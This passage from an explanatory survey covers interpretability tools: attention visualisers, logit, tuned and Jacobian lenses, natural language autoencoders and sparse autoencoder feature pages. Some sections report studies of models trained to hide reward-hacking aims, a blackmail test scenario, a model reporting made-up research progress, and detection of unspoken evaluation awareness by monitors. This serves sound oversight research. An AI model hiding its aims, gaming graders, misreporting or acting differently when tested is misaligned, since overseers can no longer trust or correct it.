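Later work has narrowed the question but not settled it. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) extended the training method for alternative attention to question answering and to judging whether one sentence follows from another, but the method failed there. The original result may therefore depend partly on easy classification tasks. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations* (2021) cites a finding by Serrano and Smith that attention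 combined with its gradient ranks words better than attention alone. According to *Order in the Court* (2021), Bastings and Filippova asked why people should want attention to be faithful when methods designed to measure importance already exist.

People still use attention to show which parts of the input mattered. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) describes a system that predicts which laws apply to a court case and highlights the sentences that received the most attention. Its designers also remove those sentences to check whether the prediction changes, as anyone publishing such a display should. In July 2026, *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* still described the use of attention as an explanation as contested, and noted that most of the evidence came from classifiers rather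 than models that generate text. On the evidence so far, an attention map reliably shows where a head drew information from but is a weak guide to why the model gave its answer.

### From single sentences to whole datasets

That record is still useful to researchers who want to know what a head does. *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (2019) presents BertViz, a tool that draws lines between the tokens of a sentence, with thicker lines for larger weights. A second view shows a thumbnail for every head in the model, so researchers don't have to open each one separately. The largest version of BERT has 384 heads. A third view breaks one weight down into the coordinates of its query and key.

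In one example of bias, GPT-2 continued "The doctor asked the nurse a question. She" as if "she" were the nurse, and continued the same text ending in "He" as if "he" were the doctor. BertViz showed an attention head that attended from "She" to "nurse" and from "He" mainly to "doctor". This is a useful starting point for a fairness audit, but it covers only two prompts, and nobody switched the head off to see whether the continuations changed. BertViz also did not display value vectors.

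An attention head that seems to link pronouns to professions in one sentence may do something else in the next. AttentionViz, a tool by Yeh, Chen and colleagues (2023), therefore plots the queries and keys of about 200 sentences as points in one picture, so that a query and a key that lie close together usually have a high attention score. To make distance match the score more closely, the tool first adds the same vector $b$ to all of a head's keys. Since $q \cdot (k + b) = q \cdot k + q \cdot b$, every score for a given query changes by the same amount, and the softmax cancels the change. The tool also stretches the queries and shrinks the keys by the same factor, which leaves every score unchanged. After these steps, distance and score had an average correlation of −0.94 in BERT and −0.79 in GPT-2.

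In a vision transformer, the plots showed one head that grouped patches by brightness and another that grouped them by hue. In GPT-2, many heads sent most of their attention to the first token, apparently as a way of doing nothing. Users can hide that token to see the remaining pattern. One of the experts who tried AttentionViz was uneasy about flattening many dimensions into two or three, which can distort distances, and asked, "How do I know if I can trust what I see?" Users could not test hypotheses with the tool, which also omitted value vectors.

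### HeadVis and its workflow

Anthropic's HeadVis adds such tests. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) used it to study heads in Claude Haiku 3.5, one of the company's smaller models. The user starts with a scatter plot of all the heads, which can be arranged by various metrics. One metric, the induction score, picks out heads that help the model repeat earlier text. If the beetle name "Glenea anticepunctata" has already appeared in a text, an induction head at the next "Glenea" attends to the token that followed it last time.

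The user then browses passages from a large dataset in which the chosen head was active. One head with a fairly high induction score attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream" in a poem. "Gleam" had not occurred earlier, so the head was not responding to ordinary repetition.

To find out why, the user can split an attention score into contributions from pairs of features. If the vector at each position is roughly a sum of feature directions $u_a$ with strengths $c_a$, the score becomes a sum over pairs:

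$$s_{ij} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} \sum_{a,b} c_a(i)\, c_b(j)\, (W_Q u_a) \cdot (W_K u_b)$$

The features come from a dictionary of ten million, built with a method related to the sparse autoencoder. For "gleam", the strongest pair combined a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line with one for a line break after an "ee" sound, so the head was matching rhymes. A similar calculation for the value vectors showed that the head then pushed the model towards predicting a line break next. HeadVis handles one pair of tokens at a time, so it can miss effects that depend on several tokens competing for attention.

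The last step is to type in new text and see whether the head behaves as expected. This step was the most valuable in two of the cases that Luger and colleagues describe.

### A head with three jobs

An earlier study had found a head that helps the model track the width of a line of text. With HeadVis, Luger and colleagues saw it do three unrelated things. It attended from one line break to an earlier one, which was the known behaviour. It also connected the parts of long words, such as "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability", and the parts of years, such as 1776, which the model splits into "1" and "776". When the researchers plotted the head's activations, the three behaviours formed separate clusters.

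A developer who had tested the head only on line breaks would have given it a simple label that was mostly wrong. The fuller description also needed correcting, because the examples and the feature pairs both suggested that the head handled every year from 1000 to 1999. When the researchers substituted one year after another into the same sentence, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. The other displays had not shown this limit, and the paper does not explain it.

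### The city that did not belong

Another head was active mostly on places and people, in ways that made little sense at first. From "Knicks" it attended to Jason Kidd, a basketball player better known for his years with the Nets, but from "Nets" it did not. Custom sentences suggested that the head attended more to whatever did not belong. From "Madrid" it attended to Messi, who never played for Real Madrid, rather than to Modrić, who did.

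To test this, the researchers generated 185 sentences that listed five cities and said they were all in one country, although one was foreign. In 98% of them, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the others. A head with no preference would do so about 20% of the time. Consistent with this, a country's query vector pointed away from the key vectors of its own cities, with an average cosine similarity of −0.47, and was unrelated to those of foreign cities (+0.01). Before the head transformed them, the vectors for countries and their own cities had been slightly similar (+0.17), so the head's matrices reversed the relation.

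In ordinary text, the rule explained much less. Some passages that activated the head had no odd one out, and others were not about places. In a text about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a". An input heatmap would have marked "a" as important and confused the reader. The feature pairs pointed to a Zambian feature at that position, and the researchers traced it to an earlier head, which had copied the information there from the name of a Zambian charity.

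When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08, as the rule predicts. But with the 51 other African countries, the median was only 0.27. Being a different country is clearly part of the reason, but something about Ivory Coast or the sentence must explain the rest. The researchers say they understand this head only partially, and their 98% figure applies to sentences they wrote for the test. A caption that gave the percentage without saying what kind of sentence was tested would mislead readers.

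### What the public can use

The public version of HeadVis has fewer working features than the one Anthropic's researchers used. It omits the function that ranks all heads by their attention between two chosen tokens, which had helped to trace the Zambian feature. Anthropic's code repository, *headvis*, contains the display and outlines of the programs that must supply its data. Users have to complete those programs for their own model, and the instructions suggest having Claude do it. The outlines include a place for custom text, but not the working code for typing it in. Splitting scores into feature pairs also requires a trained dictionary of features for the user's model. Anthropic does not maintain the code.

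Most people will find it easier to start with Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring the insides of models. In *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, Lin and Chanin (2026) announced in June that the site hosted HeadVis pages for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models. Visitors can search for heads by metric, browse examples, link to a single head's page and download the data. This lets outsiders check whether a published example is typical of a head. Finding a limit such as 1986 requires custom text, and users of Anthropic's code must first write the software to support it.

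## Reading a model's internal states as words and sentences

Attention displays show where a head took information from. To learn what the information was, researchers have to translate the residual stream, which is a list of thousands of numbers at each layer and token position. A lens is a calculation that turns this list into something readable, usually a ranking of words from the model's vocabulary. The blogger mischief (2026) draws a family tree of the many existing lenses in *the logit lens zoo*. The logit lens, the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens matter most for published displays. A newer method, the natural language autoencoder, produces whole paragraphs.

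### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The logit lens comes from a 2020 blog post about GPT-2, *interpreting GPT*. To score the possible next tokens, a model multiplies its final stream by an output matrix, $W_U$, and researchers call the scores logits. The logit lens applies the same last step to the stream $h_\ell$ at an earlier layer $\ell$, as if the remaining layers did not exist:

$$\text{logit lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

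The function "norm" rescales the vector to a standard size, as the model does before its own output. The shortcut is reasonable because each layer adds to the same stream, so the vector halfway through is an unfinished version of the final one. The shortcut also takes little compute and needs no training. But it works only if the direction for "dog" at the last layer also means "dog" at layer 20. If earlier layers use different directions, the lens gives nonsense or, worse, a sensible word that is wrong.

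*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) describes a correction. It treats the stream at each layer as a provisional prediction of the next token, which the following layers refine. For each layer, the researchers train a translator consisting of a matrix $A_\ell$ and a vector $b_\ell$:

$$\text{tuned lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\big)$$

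Training adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ until the reading matches the model's final output as closely as possible. The resulting lens predicts that output better and more reliably than the logit lens.

A translator can predict a model's output well and still describe its internal state poorly. Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model might work out the answer in two steps, first "spider" and then "8". Training a translator to match the output encourages it to turn the "spider" state straight into "8", which hides the intermediate step. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) found in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that the tuned lens tends to skip ahead like this, and they consider it less useful than the plain logit lens for looking at intermediate steps.

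### The Jacobian lens

In a July 2026 paper, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens. It measures which words a small change in the model's internal state would make the model more likely to write, immediately or later in the text.

A Jacobian is a table of gradients. Here, the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the amount by which coordinate $i$ of the final stream moves when coordinate $j$ of the earlier stream moves slightly. The researchers compute this table for a state at position $t$ and its effect at every position $t'$ from there onwards, then average over positions and over 1,000 prompts that resemble training text:

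$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\text{prompt},\,t,\,t' \ge t}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

The average is a single matrix for each layer, which anyone can reuse on new prompts:

$$\text{Jacobian lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, this is the logit lens again.

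A toy model shows the difference. Suppose the stream has only two coordinates, the first giving the score for "cat" and the second the score for "dog", and leave out the normalisation. Halfway through the model, the stream is $h = (2, 0)$. The later layers swap the two coordinates, which in this case means adding $(-2, 2)$, so the stream ends at $(0, 2)$. The logit lens ignores the swap and gives "cat" a probability of

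$$\frac{e^2}{e^2 + e^0} = \frac{7.39}{8.39} = 0.88$$

A small increase in the first coordinate now would become an equal increase in the second coordinate at the end, and vice versa. The Jacobian is therefore

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Jh = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the Jacobian lens reads "dog" at 0.88, which is what the model will in fact output.

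In a real model, the Jacobian changes from one prompt to the next. Gurnee and colleagues average it to separate the model's general tendency to output a word from how it uses the concept in a particular text. But averaging can hide differences between prompts, as the toy model shows. If the later layers swapped the coordinates in half of all prompts and left them alone in the other half, every entry of $J$ would be ½. The lens would then give "cat" and "dog" 0.50 each, although the model would strongly favour one of them in every prompt.

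The tuned lens would also learn the swap in the first example. The two methods differ when later layers compute something new, as they do between "spider" and "8". The tuned lens learns any reliable link between a state and the final output, including the results of steps the model has not yet taken. A Jacobian measures only how a tiny change to the current state affects the output, so it mostly leaves out those later steps.

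### What the reader sees

Readers usually see a lens's output as a grid, like the one in InTraVisTo, where each cell shows the word that the lens ranks first at that layer and position. In Gurnee and colleagues' viewer, hovering over a cell opens a longer list, and "pinning" a word brings up a heatmap of how highly it ranks in every cell.

In their introductory example, they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. The model only counted to five, but the grid contained "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer, along with "thoughts" and "consciousness". In the last few rows, the next token of the answer replaced these words. This change is another reason not to draw strong conclusions from the low ranks that Basu and colleagues found for words such as "emergency" at the final layer.

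The choice of lens can completely change what a cell shows. In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026), researchers told models to think of a sport without naming it. One model wrote about a boot striking "a sphere". At a middle layer, the Jacobian lens gave the unnamed sport a probability of 0.54, while the logit lens produced fragments of punctuation at about 0.001. The contrast was smaller in Huginn-0125, a model that runs the same layers repeatedly, because the logit lens already showed the right word weakly and the Jacobian lens strengthened it. Readers need to know which lens was used, so a caption that says only "the model's internal state" is incomplete.

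A grid also gives its maker many words to choose from. Gurnee and colleagues sample 25 layers, so a 20-token prompt fills 500 cells, and listing the ten highest-ranked words in each makes 5,000 entries. Someone who searches them for a hint of guilt or fear will probably find one. A fair display would include the neighbouring cells and how often the circled word appears in unrelated prompts.

### What the lens found in Claude

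The strongest readings in the workspace paper come from comparisons. In two prompts that differ only in the dose, a user mentions taking Tylenol and writes that "all my pain is gone". At the word "is", before the user had asked for anything, the top readings were "safely", "safe" and "maximum" for 1,000 mg, and "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING" for 8,000 mg. Gurnee and colleagues ran the same prompts through the base model, the version before it is trained to act as an assistant. Its readings were "pain", "now" and "feels" at both doses. A hospital with an open model could do the same with its triage messages by changing one symptom and comparing the readings from the same cell.

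Other readings showed steps towards an answer. For the question about the animal that spins webs, "spider" appeared at the middle layers. When the researchers asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", they found "big" in English alongside the Chinese answer. When Claude Opus 4.5 had to compute (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 topped the ranking at successive depths.

The lens also suggested explanations for odd behaviour. An automated auditor gave Opus 4.5 invented search results about Anthropic disbanding its interpretability team. The model didn't mention them in its reply and instead reported made-up research progress. As the model read the search results, the lens ranked "fake", "injection" and "fraud" highly, which suggests that the model had classed the results as a prompt injection, a text planted to manipulate it. The researchers also examined a model that others had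 trained to exploit biases in its automated graders and to hide this aim. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 words even for neutral questions such as "What is 17 times 23?" They never appeared in a comparison model without the hidden aim, and neither word appeared with the logit lens.

All of these could be labels for information the model never uses. To check, the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", and the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Similar swaps gave the expected answer in 70% of trials on 50 two-step questions in Sonnet 4.5. So the words often correspond to something the model relies on, but a reader can't assume that the word in any single cell does.

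Gurnee and colleagues conclude that models have a "global workspace", a term from neuroscience for a small store of information that many processes in the brain can use. They take no position on whether models have experiences. The grid can be useful even to readers who don't accept the comparison with brains.

### How a grid can mislead

A word in the grid can belong to an option that the model rejects. In one scenario, Sonnet 4.5 acts as an email assistant and learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Before the model wrote anything, the lens showed "leverage", "threatening" and "murder", but Sonnet 4.5 did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs across six versions of the scenario. A screenshot of those words alone would therefore be misleadingly alarming. The model's written reasoning usually identified the situation as a test, and the lens had also shown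 "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt.

Asking a model to avoid a concept can make that concept appear in its internal states. When researchers told models to ignore a concept while copying an unrelated sentence, the concept appeared more often than it did without any instruction. Just mentioning the concept could have almost as much effect as telling the model to concentrate on it.

The readings can also include words related to those in the text. After the model read the single word "shark", the words "whale", "submarine" and "ocean" already ranked high in its state. When the model read a list of 80 words from one category, nearly all of them appeared in the readings after it had read only the first few. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those read so far appeared at any one point. A grid can therefore contain the name of an animal, a drug or a disease that the text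 never mentions.

A word's absence from the lens's readings is also hard to interpret. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model passages with line breaks at a regular width. The model continued one passage with breaks in about the right places, although no numbers appeared among the top readings. When they asked for the line width, numbers appeared at 20 positions and the model answered "46". The model evidently had the information in both cases, but the lens showed it only when the task required the model to report it. The directions that the lens can read accounted for at most 10% of the variation in the model's activations.

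The paper is frank about other limits:

- **Single tokens.** The lens can name only concepts that have a one-token name. "Prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and the reader has to put them together.
- **No relations.** "Spider", "legs" and "eight" in one cell do not reveal how the model connects them.
- **Early layers.** Readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. The researchers do not know whether those layers hold nothing that could be put into words or whether the lens fails to read it.
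- **Unexplained words.** Some readings in later layers make no sense either, and the researchers have not measured how often this happens.

Anthropic's summary for general readers accurately describes the lens as linking each word to a pattern of activity that makes Claude more likely to use that word sooner or later. The caption "The model is thinking about murder" goes well beyond that description. A better caption would be "This state makes the model more likely to mention murder, here or later".

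*J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* is a public collection of lenses for eight open models. For one of them, Qwen3.6-27B, it includes a "template lens" that addresses the single-token limit by comparing each state with about 13,000 words and phrases, such as "ice cream" and "New Zealand". This lets a display name a concept in several words, but it still can't name concepts that the people who built the lens left off the list.

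### What outsiders found

In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, an outside researcher evaluates the paper at Anthropic's request. The reviewer accepts the main claim, that models keep intermediate results in a kind of working memory, and agrees that the Jacobian lens reads this memory better than the logit lens does. The evidence for finer details about this memory seemed weaker to the reviewer. The lens should help auditors come up with hypotheses, but the reviewer expects many false positives and does not expect it to catch everything important. The reviewer also asks for data on how often the lens is wrong, which the paper does not supply.

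The reviewer and two junior colleagues also repeated parts of the work on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model that anyone can download. They reproduced the multilingual results and found that asking the model to hold a concept in mind had a moderate effect. The poetry and arithmetic experiments failed, perhaps because the team made errors or because Qwen is weaker than Claude.

On the two-step questions, exchanging the direction for the final answer worked better in Qwen than exchanging the one for the intermediate step. The directions for "France" and "Paris" are probably related, so "France" could appear in a grid because of that relation and not because the model used it to reach "Paris". In Sonnet 4.5, exchanging the intermediate concept took effect at earlier layers than exchanging the answer, as one would expect if the model computed the intermediate concept first. A designer who wants to present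 a column of words as a chain of reasoning needs this kind of test for the model in question.

According to the review, the Jacobian lens improves on the logit lens mostly because it includes later tokens. Versions that consider only the next token beat the logit lens by a small margin. Later tokens matter because a model processing "Michael Jordan" retrieves facts such as "basketball" at the name itself, long before it is clear whether they will be needed. At that point, "basketball" is unlikely to be the next word but quite likely to appear later.

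The same team found that Qwen's readings for puns, crossword clues, lines of poetry and gibberish included Chinese phrases such as "what does it mean", which are single tokens in Qwen's vocabulary. Claude's vocabulary might have hidden this pattern. The reviewer tentatively thinks the phrases mark an attempt to work out what kind of text this is. If so, what a lens can show depends partly on which phrases are single tokens.

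An independent attempt to reproduce the Jacobian lens's advantage over the logit lens on GPT-2 failed. The logit lens recovered the model's next token better at all 11 layers tested in the small version and at 22 of 23 in the medium one. Next-token prediction is a limited test of the Jacobian lens, which is not designed for it and, in Claude, hardly predicts the next token before the last few layers. But the Jacobian lens also did worse at predicting the five tokens after the next one, a task that should have suited it.

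Model size is a plausible reason. The larger of the two GPT-2 models has 355 million parameters, and the Qwen model has about 75 times as many. Gurnee and colleagues studied large commercial models and say they do not know whether small ones have a similar workspace. The GPT-2 test also showed that a lens can score well by ranking commas and other common tokens highly whatever the text says. Anyone publishing a grid for a small model should first compare both lenses on prompts whose intermediate steps are known.

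Making the comparison does not take much compute. The paper used 1,000 prompts to compute the average, but ten work almost as well, and the reviewer's team used 25. For a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters, a lens based on four prompts took about an hour on eight high-end processors. Neuronpedia hosts ready-made readings for several open models. Lenses of this kind can now be compared on a benchmark called WorkspaceBench, and mischief recommends reading about it before choosing a lens.

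### Descriptions in whole sentences

A list of words leaves the reader to guess how the words fit together. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, also at Anthropic, published a method that produces paragraphs instead. They present it in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*.

A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models, both of which begin as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation $h$ in place of one of the tokens in its prompt and writes a description $z$. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards the pair for making the rebuilt vector $\hat{h}(z)$ as close as possible to the original, which means reducing the average squared distance between them:

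$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|h - \hat{h}(z)\big\|^2$$

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones that led to better reconstructions more likely.

Copies of the model do not know at first what to do with an activation in the middle of a prompt, and the verbalizer writes nonsense. The researchers therefore start by training both parts on summaries of ordinary text, written by Claude Opus 4.5. They measure success as the fraction of variance explained, which compares the error with that of always guessing the average activation $\bar{h}$:

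$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar{h}\|^2}$$

A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than guessing the average, and 1 means it is perfect. The score is about 0.3 to 0.4 after the summaries, and full training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

The reader sees a transcript and can click on a token to open a description of the activation at that position, written in short paragraphs with bold headings. This format comes from the summaries used at the start of training, so it is not evidence that the model organises its own information that way. Each autoencoder covers one layer in the middle or later part of the model, so unlike a lens grid, it cannot show how a state develops from layer to layer.

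### Why a good reconstruction can contain false sentences

The only test in training is whether the reconstructor gets close to the right vector. Training never compares the description with the text the model was reading or with what the model computes, so a false sentence can pass in several ways.

A description may get a detail wrong and still help the reconstructor rebuild the vector. For example, the text might discuss a royal dynasty without naming anyone, while the description mentions a particular king. The king's name indicates the country, the period and the subject, so it may bring the rebuilt vector closer to the original than a vague but true sentence would. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report errors of this type.

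If the reconstructor has learned to ignore a certain kind of remark, the verbalizer can also include such remarks, true or false, with little effect on the reconstruction score. In principle, the two models could even develop a private code in which ordinary words carry unusual meanings. An added penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to normal language, which makes the text readable but does not make it accurate. A score of 0.6 to 0.8 also leaves 20% to 40% of the variance unexplained, which may include what the reader is looking for.

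One of their own examples shows that a description can mix true and false details. The prompt asked for a rhyming couplet and gave its first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The description of the model's internal state at the end of that line repeatedly mentioned a rabbit, and Claude Opus 4.6 did end the couplet with "rabbit". The same description mentioned a heading, "Foolish poetry!", and quoted a sentence about wearing a white jacket, neither of which was in the prompt. A reader can spot these inventions by comparing the description with the prompt, but can't check a statement about what the model intends or suspects that way.

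Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that false claims usually fit the theme of the text. Claims that recur in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens are also more likely to be true. The researchers therefore look for repeated themes and distrust isolated details. A public display could help readers do the same by showing descriptions from neighbouring tokens together and marking the claims that recur. It could also mark statements that contradict the prompt, since software can find many of these without access to the model.

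The researchers also checked the descriptions against separate evidence. When they edited the description of the couplet to mention a mouse, rebuilt the activation and steered the model in the corresponding direction, the rhyme changed about half the time. A more useful case began with a fault in an early version of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model was treating irrelevant cues as signs that the user's first language was Russian. This led the team to check the training data, where they found questions translated into English but paired with answers still in the original language. The case is convincing because the fault in the data was real whether or not the descriptions were accurate.

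The Russian example also raises an ethical issue, because the descriptions can include a user's gender or occupation when the model could infer it from the conversation. These details are useful for testing whether a model treats people differently, since they may show that it has inferred a characteristic its answer does not mention. But they also leave a written record of a personal inference about the user, which may be false because the model inferred wrongly or because the verbalizer described an inference the model never made.

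### Monitoring models with these tools

Companies most want to use such tools to find out when a model recognises a test without saying so, since a model that behaves well only during tests is dangerous. Nobody can directly observe what the model has recognised, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the tool's descriptions change as they should. The descriptions mentioned evaluation more often for test conversations than for real ones, and less often after the researchers rewrote the tests to be more realistic. These results support using the method to compare groups of conversations, but they are much weaker evidence that a description of any one conversation is right.

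*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports a stricter test from November. It uses a purpose-built model that emits a marker in some of its responses. The researchers applied the Jacobian lens just before each response and tried to predict whether the marker would follow. They scored the lens once with Anthropic's list of testing-related words and once with their own longer list. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect score is 1.

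| Set of prompts | Anthropic's list | Longer list |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 0.676 | 0.821 |
| BBH | 0.542 | 0.777 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.519 | 0.657 |
| Triggers | 0.446 | 0.516 |
| Median | 0.531 | 0.717 |

With Anthropic's word list, the lens was barely better than guessing. The longer list helped considerably, so much of the weakness came from the choice of words rather than the lens. Even with the longer list, results ranged from fairly good to useless, depending on the prompts. The researchers also tried an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activations. It scored 0.562 on WildChat, so its fluent answers did not guarantee better detection. A company that reports "no sign of evaluation awareness" should publish its word list and the list's score on a test like this one.

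Agreement between tools is only limited evidence that they are right. Anthropic compared the Jacobian lens with natural language autoencoders in audits of the same models. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* notes that the two performed about equally well in some settings, but the lens did much worse at detecting language switching and reward hacking. The reviewer was not sure that the answers used for scoring were correct, because those answers relied partly on the autoencoders. Both methods also depend on how the model represents words, so they may share some errors.

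In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey wrote that translating internal activity into text was proving tractable and that tools for doing so were becoming the basis of monitors Anthropic runs in production. The team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary defence. For now, it is reasonable to use a reading to flag a conversation for human review, but the reviewer should base any decision on the conversation itself and know that the tool's stated reason for the alert may be made up.

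## Mapping features, neurons and circuits

A lens can show "spider", "legs" and "eight" in one cell of a grid, but not how the model gets from one to another. To trace those steps, researchers divide activations into smaller parts, work out what each part represents, and draw the connections between them. The parts can be features, which a second network has to learn, or the model's own neurons. Most recent displays use features because single neurons seemed too muddled to label, but work from late 2026 has reopened the question of which to use.

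### Rewriting an activation as a few features

A sparse autoencoder turns an activation $x$ into a long list of feature strengths $z$, nearly all of them zero, and then tries to rebuild the activation from the list:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of $W_{dec}$ is the direction of one feature, so the rebuilt activation $\hat{x}$ is a sum of directions multiplied by their strengths, plus a constant. Training reduces a loss with two terms:

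$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the total strength of the features, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Some versions limit the number of active features instead.

Suppose an activation has two coordinates, (3, 4), and the dictionary has three directions of length one: "France" (1, 0), "tower" (0, 1) and "Eiffel Tower" (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder can rebuild the activation exactly as 3 × "France" + 4 × "tower", with a total strength of 7, or as 5 × "Eiffel Tower", with a total strength of 5. If $\lambda$ is 0.1, the losses are 0.7 and 0.5, so training favours the single specific feature.

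The "France" feature is then zero on a text about the Eiffel Tower. Researchers call this feature absorption. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a feature for US cities except New York and Los Angeles. Counting how often the "France" feature is active would therefore underestimate how often a model deals with France.

Dictionary features are also narrower than the concepts people use. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them. They found none, and larger dictionaries had even narrower features.

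The reconstruction also loses information. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated how much a model's predictions worsen when the residual stream at one layer is replaced with its reconstruction. With this replacement, the model usually predicted text about as well as one trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the compute. This was a rough estimate for the autoencoders of 2024, but the problem is general, because a feature browser can't show what the features miss.

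### What a feature page contains

Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, has 2,304 numbers in its residual stream. The autoencoders that *ConceptViz* uses rewrite them as 16,384 features at each of 26 layers, or about 426,000 features in total. That is too many to label by hand, so software builds a page for each feature.

The software runs a collection of texts through the model and records the feature's strength at every token. For the Gemma features, the website Neuronpedia used 36,864 passages of 128 tokens, or about 4.7 million tokens. The feature's page shows the passages where the feature was strongest, with the active tokens highlighted. An activation histogram shows how many tokens had each strength, usually leaving out the zeros.

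A third part lists the words that the feature promotes or suppresses. The software computes this list by multiplying the feature's direction by the model's output matrix, which is equivalent to applying the logit lens to the feature alone. Ameisen and colleagues find the list more meaningful for features in later layers. Finally, another language model reads the top passages and writes a label. GPT-4o-mini wrote the labels for the Gemma features. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from automatic labels but generally found human ones more reliable.

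Neuronpedia can show several kinds of parts for the same model. For Llama 3.3 70B, visitors can open pages for neurons, features from an autoencoder, or attention heads in HeadVis.

### How top examples mislead

Suppose a feature labelled "kidney failure" in a hospital's model is active on 5,000 tokens, and its page shows the 20 with the strongest activations. All 20 concern kidney failure, which fits the label, but they are only 0.4% of the cases. The other 4,980 might come from any passage about dialysis, blood tests or water filters. The histogram would show that most activations are weaker than those in the examples, but not what text produced them.

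When Ameisen and colleagues studied how a model completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one of the features they grouped under his name responded more strongly to the word "synergy" than to his name. Someone reading the feature's top examples would not have guessed its role in an answer about basketball.

The same researchers could check their labels for arithmetic features by running all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They had labelled one feature "the sum ends in 5" because numbers ending in 5 followed its top examples. The full grid of sums showed that it responded when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9, but not to other sums ending in 5, such as 7 + 8. The researchers made many such mistakes, and they expect labels to be worse for less clear-cut subjects, such as the many gradations of refusing a request.

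A label tested at one strength of a feature may also fail at another, because more of the feature may not mean more of the same concept. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single direction that steered a model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly it was added. Hewitt built the direction for this purpose, so the result does not show how often ordinary features behave this way.

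A better page samples passages from the whole range of activation strengths, as Anthropic's pages do. It should also let readers type in near misses, which for the hospital's feature might include a note about a healthy kidney or a failing liver.

### Finding the feature for a concept

ConceptViz is for analysts who start with a concept and don't know which layer or feature to look at, while feature pages are convenient for those who already have a feature in mind.

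ConceptViz helps the analyst rephrase an ambiguous query, such as "interest", which can mean a loan payment, a hobby or attention. It then shows how closely each layer's autoencoder matches the query. The analyst picks an autoencoder and sees its features on a map, with the relevant regions highlighted. Clicking on a feature opens its examples.

Two further views let the analyst test the choice. In one, the analyst types a sentence and sees how strongly the feature responds to each token. If it does not respond, the tool suggests other features that respond in a similar way. In the other, the analyst strengthens or weakens the feature and sees how the model's output changes. These checks matter because GPT-4o-mini writes the labels from top examples, a method with all the faults described above.

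### What a two-dimensional map can show

Maps of features or prompts reduce thousands of dimensions to two, and no method can do this without distortion. Any two feature directions of length one at right angles are $\sqrt{2}$ apart, but a flat map can hold only three points at equal distances from one another. A map of thousands of features at nearly right angles therefore has to show differences in distance that hardly exist in the original space.

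Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the two directions along which the points vary most and projects the data onto the plane they define. Projection never increases the distance between two points, so points that are far apart on an unstretched PCA map are at least that far apart in the original data. Points that look close may still be distant in a direction that the map leaves out. The caption should give the share of the variation that the two axes capture.

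The methods t-SNE and UMAP try to keep neighbours together instead. For each point $i$, t-SNE turns distances into similarities:

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{e^{-\|x_i - x_j\|^2 / 2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_{k \neq i} e^{-\|x_i - x_k\|^2 / 2\sigma_i^2}}$$

It then arranges the points on the page so that a similar formula, applied to their positions, gives similar values. The software sets the width $\sigma_i$ separately for each point, making it small in crowded regions and large in sparse ones, so that every point has about the same effective number of neighbours. A tight cluster and a loose one can therefore come out the same size.

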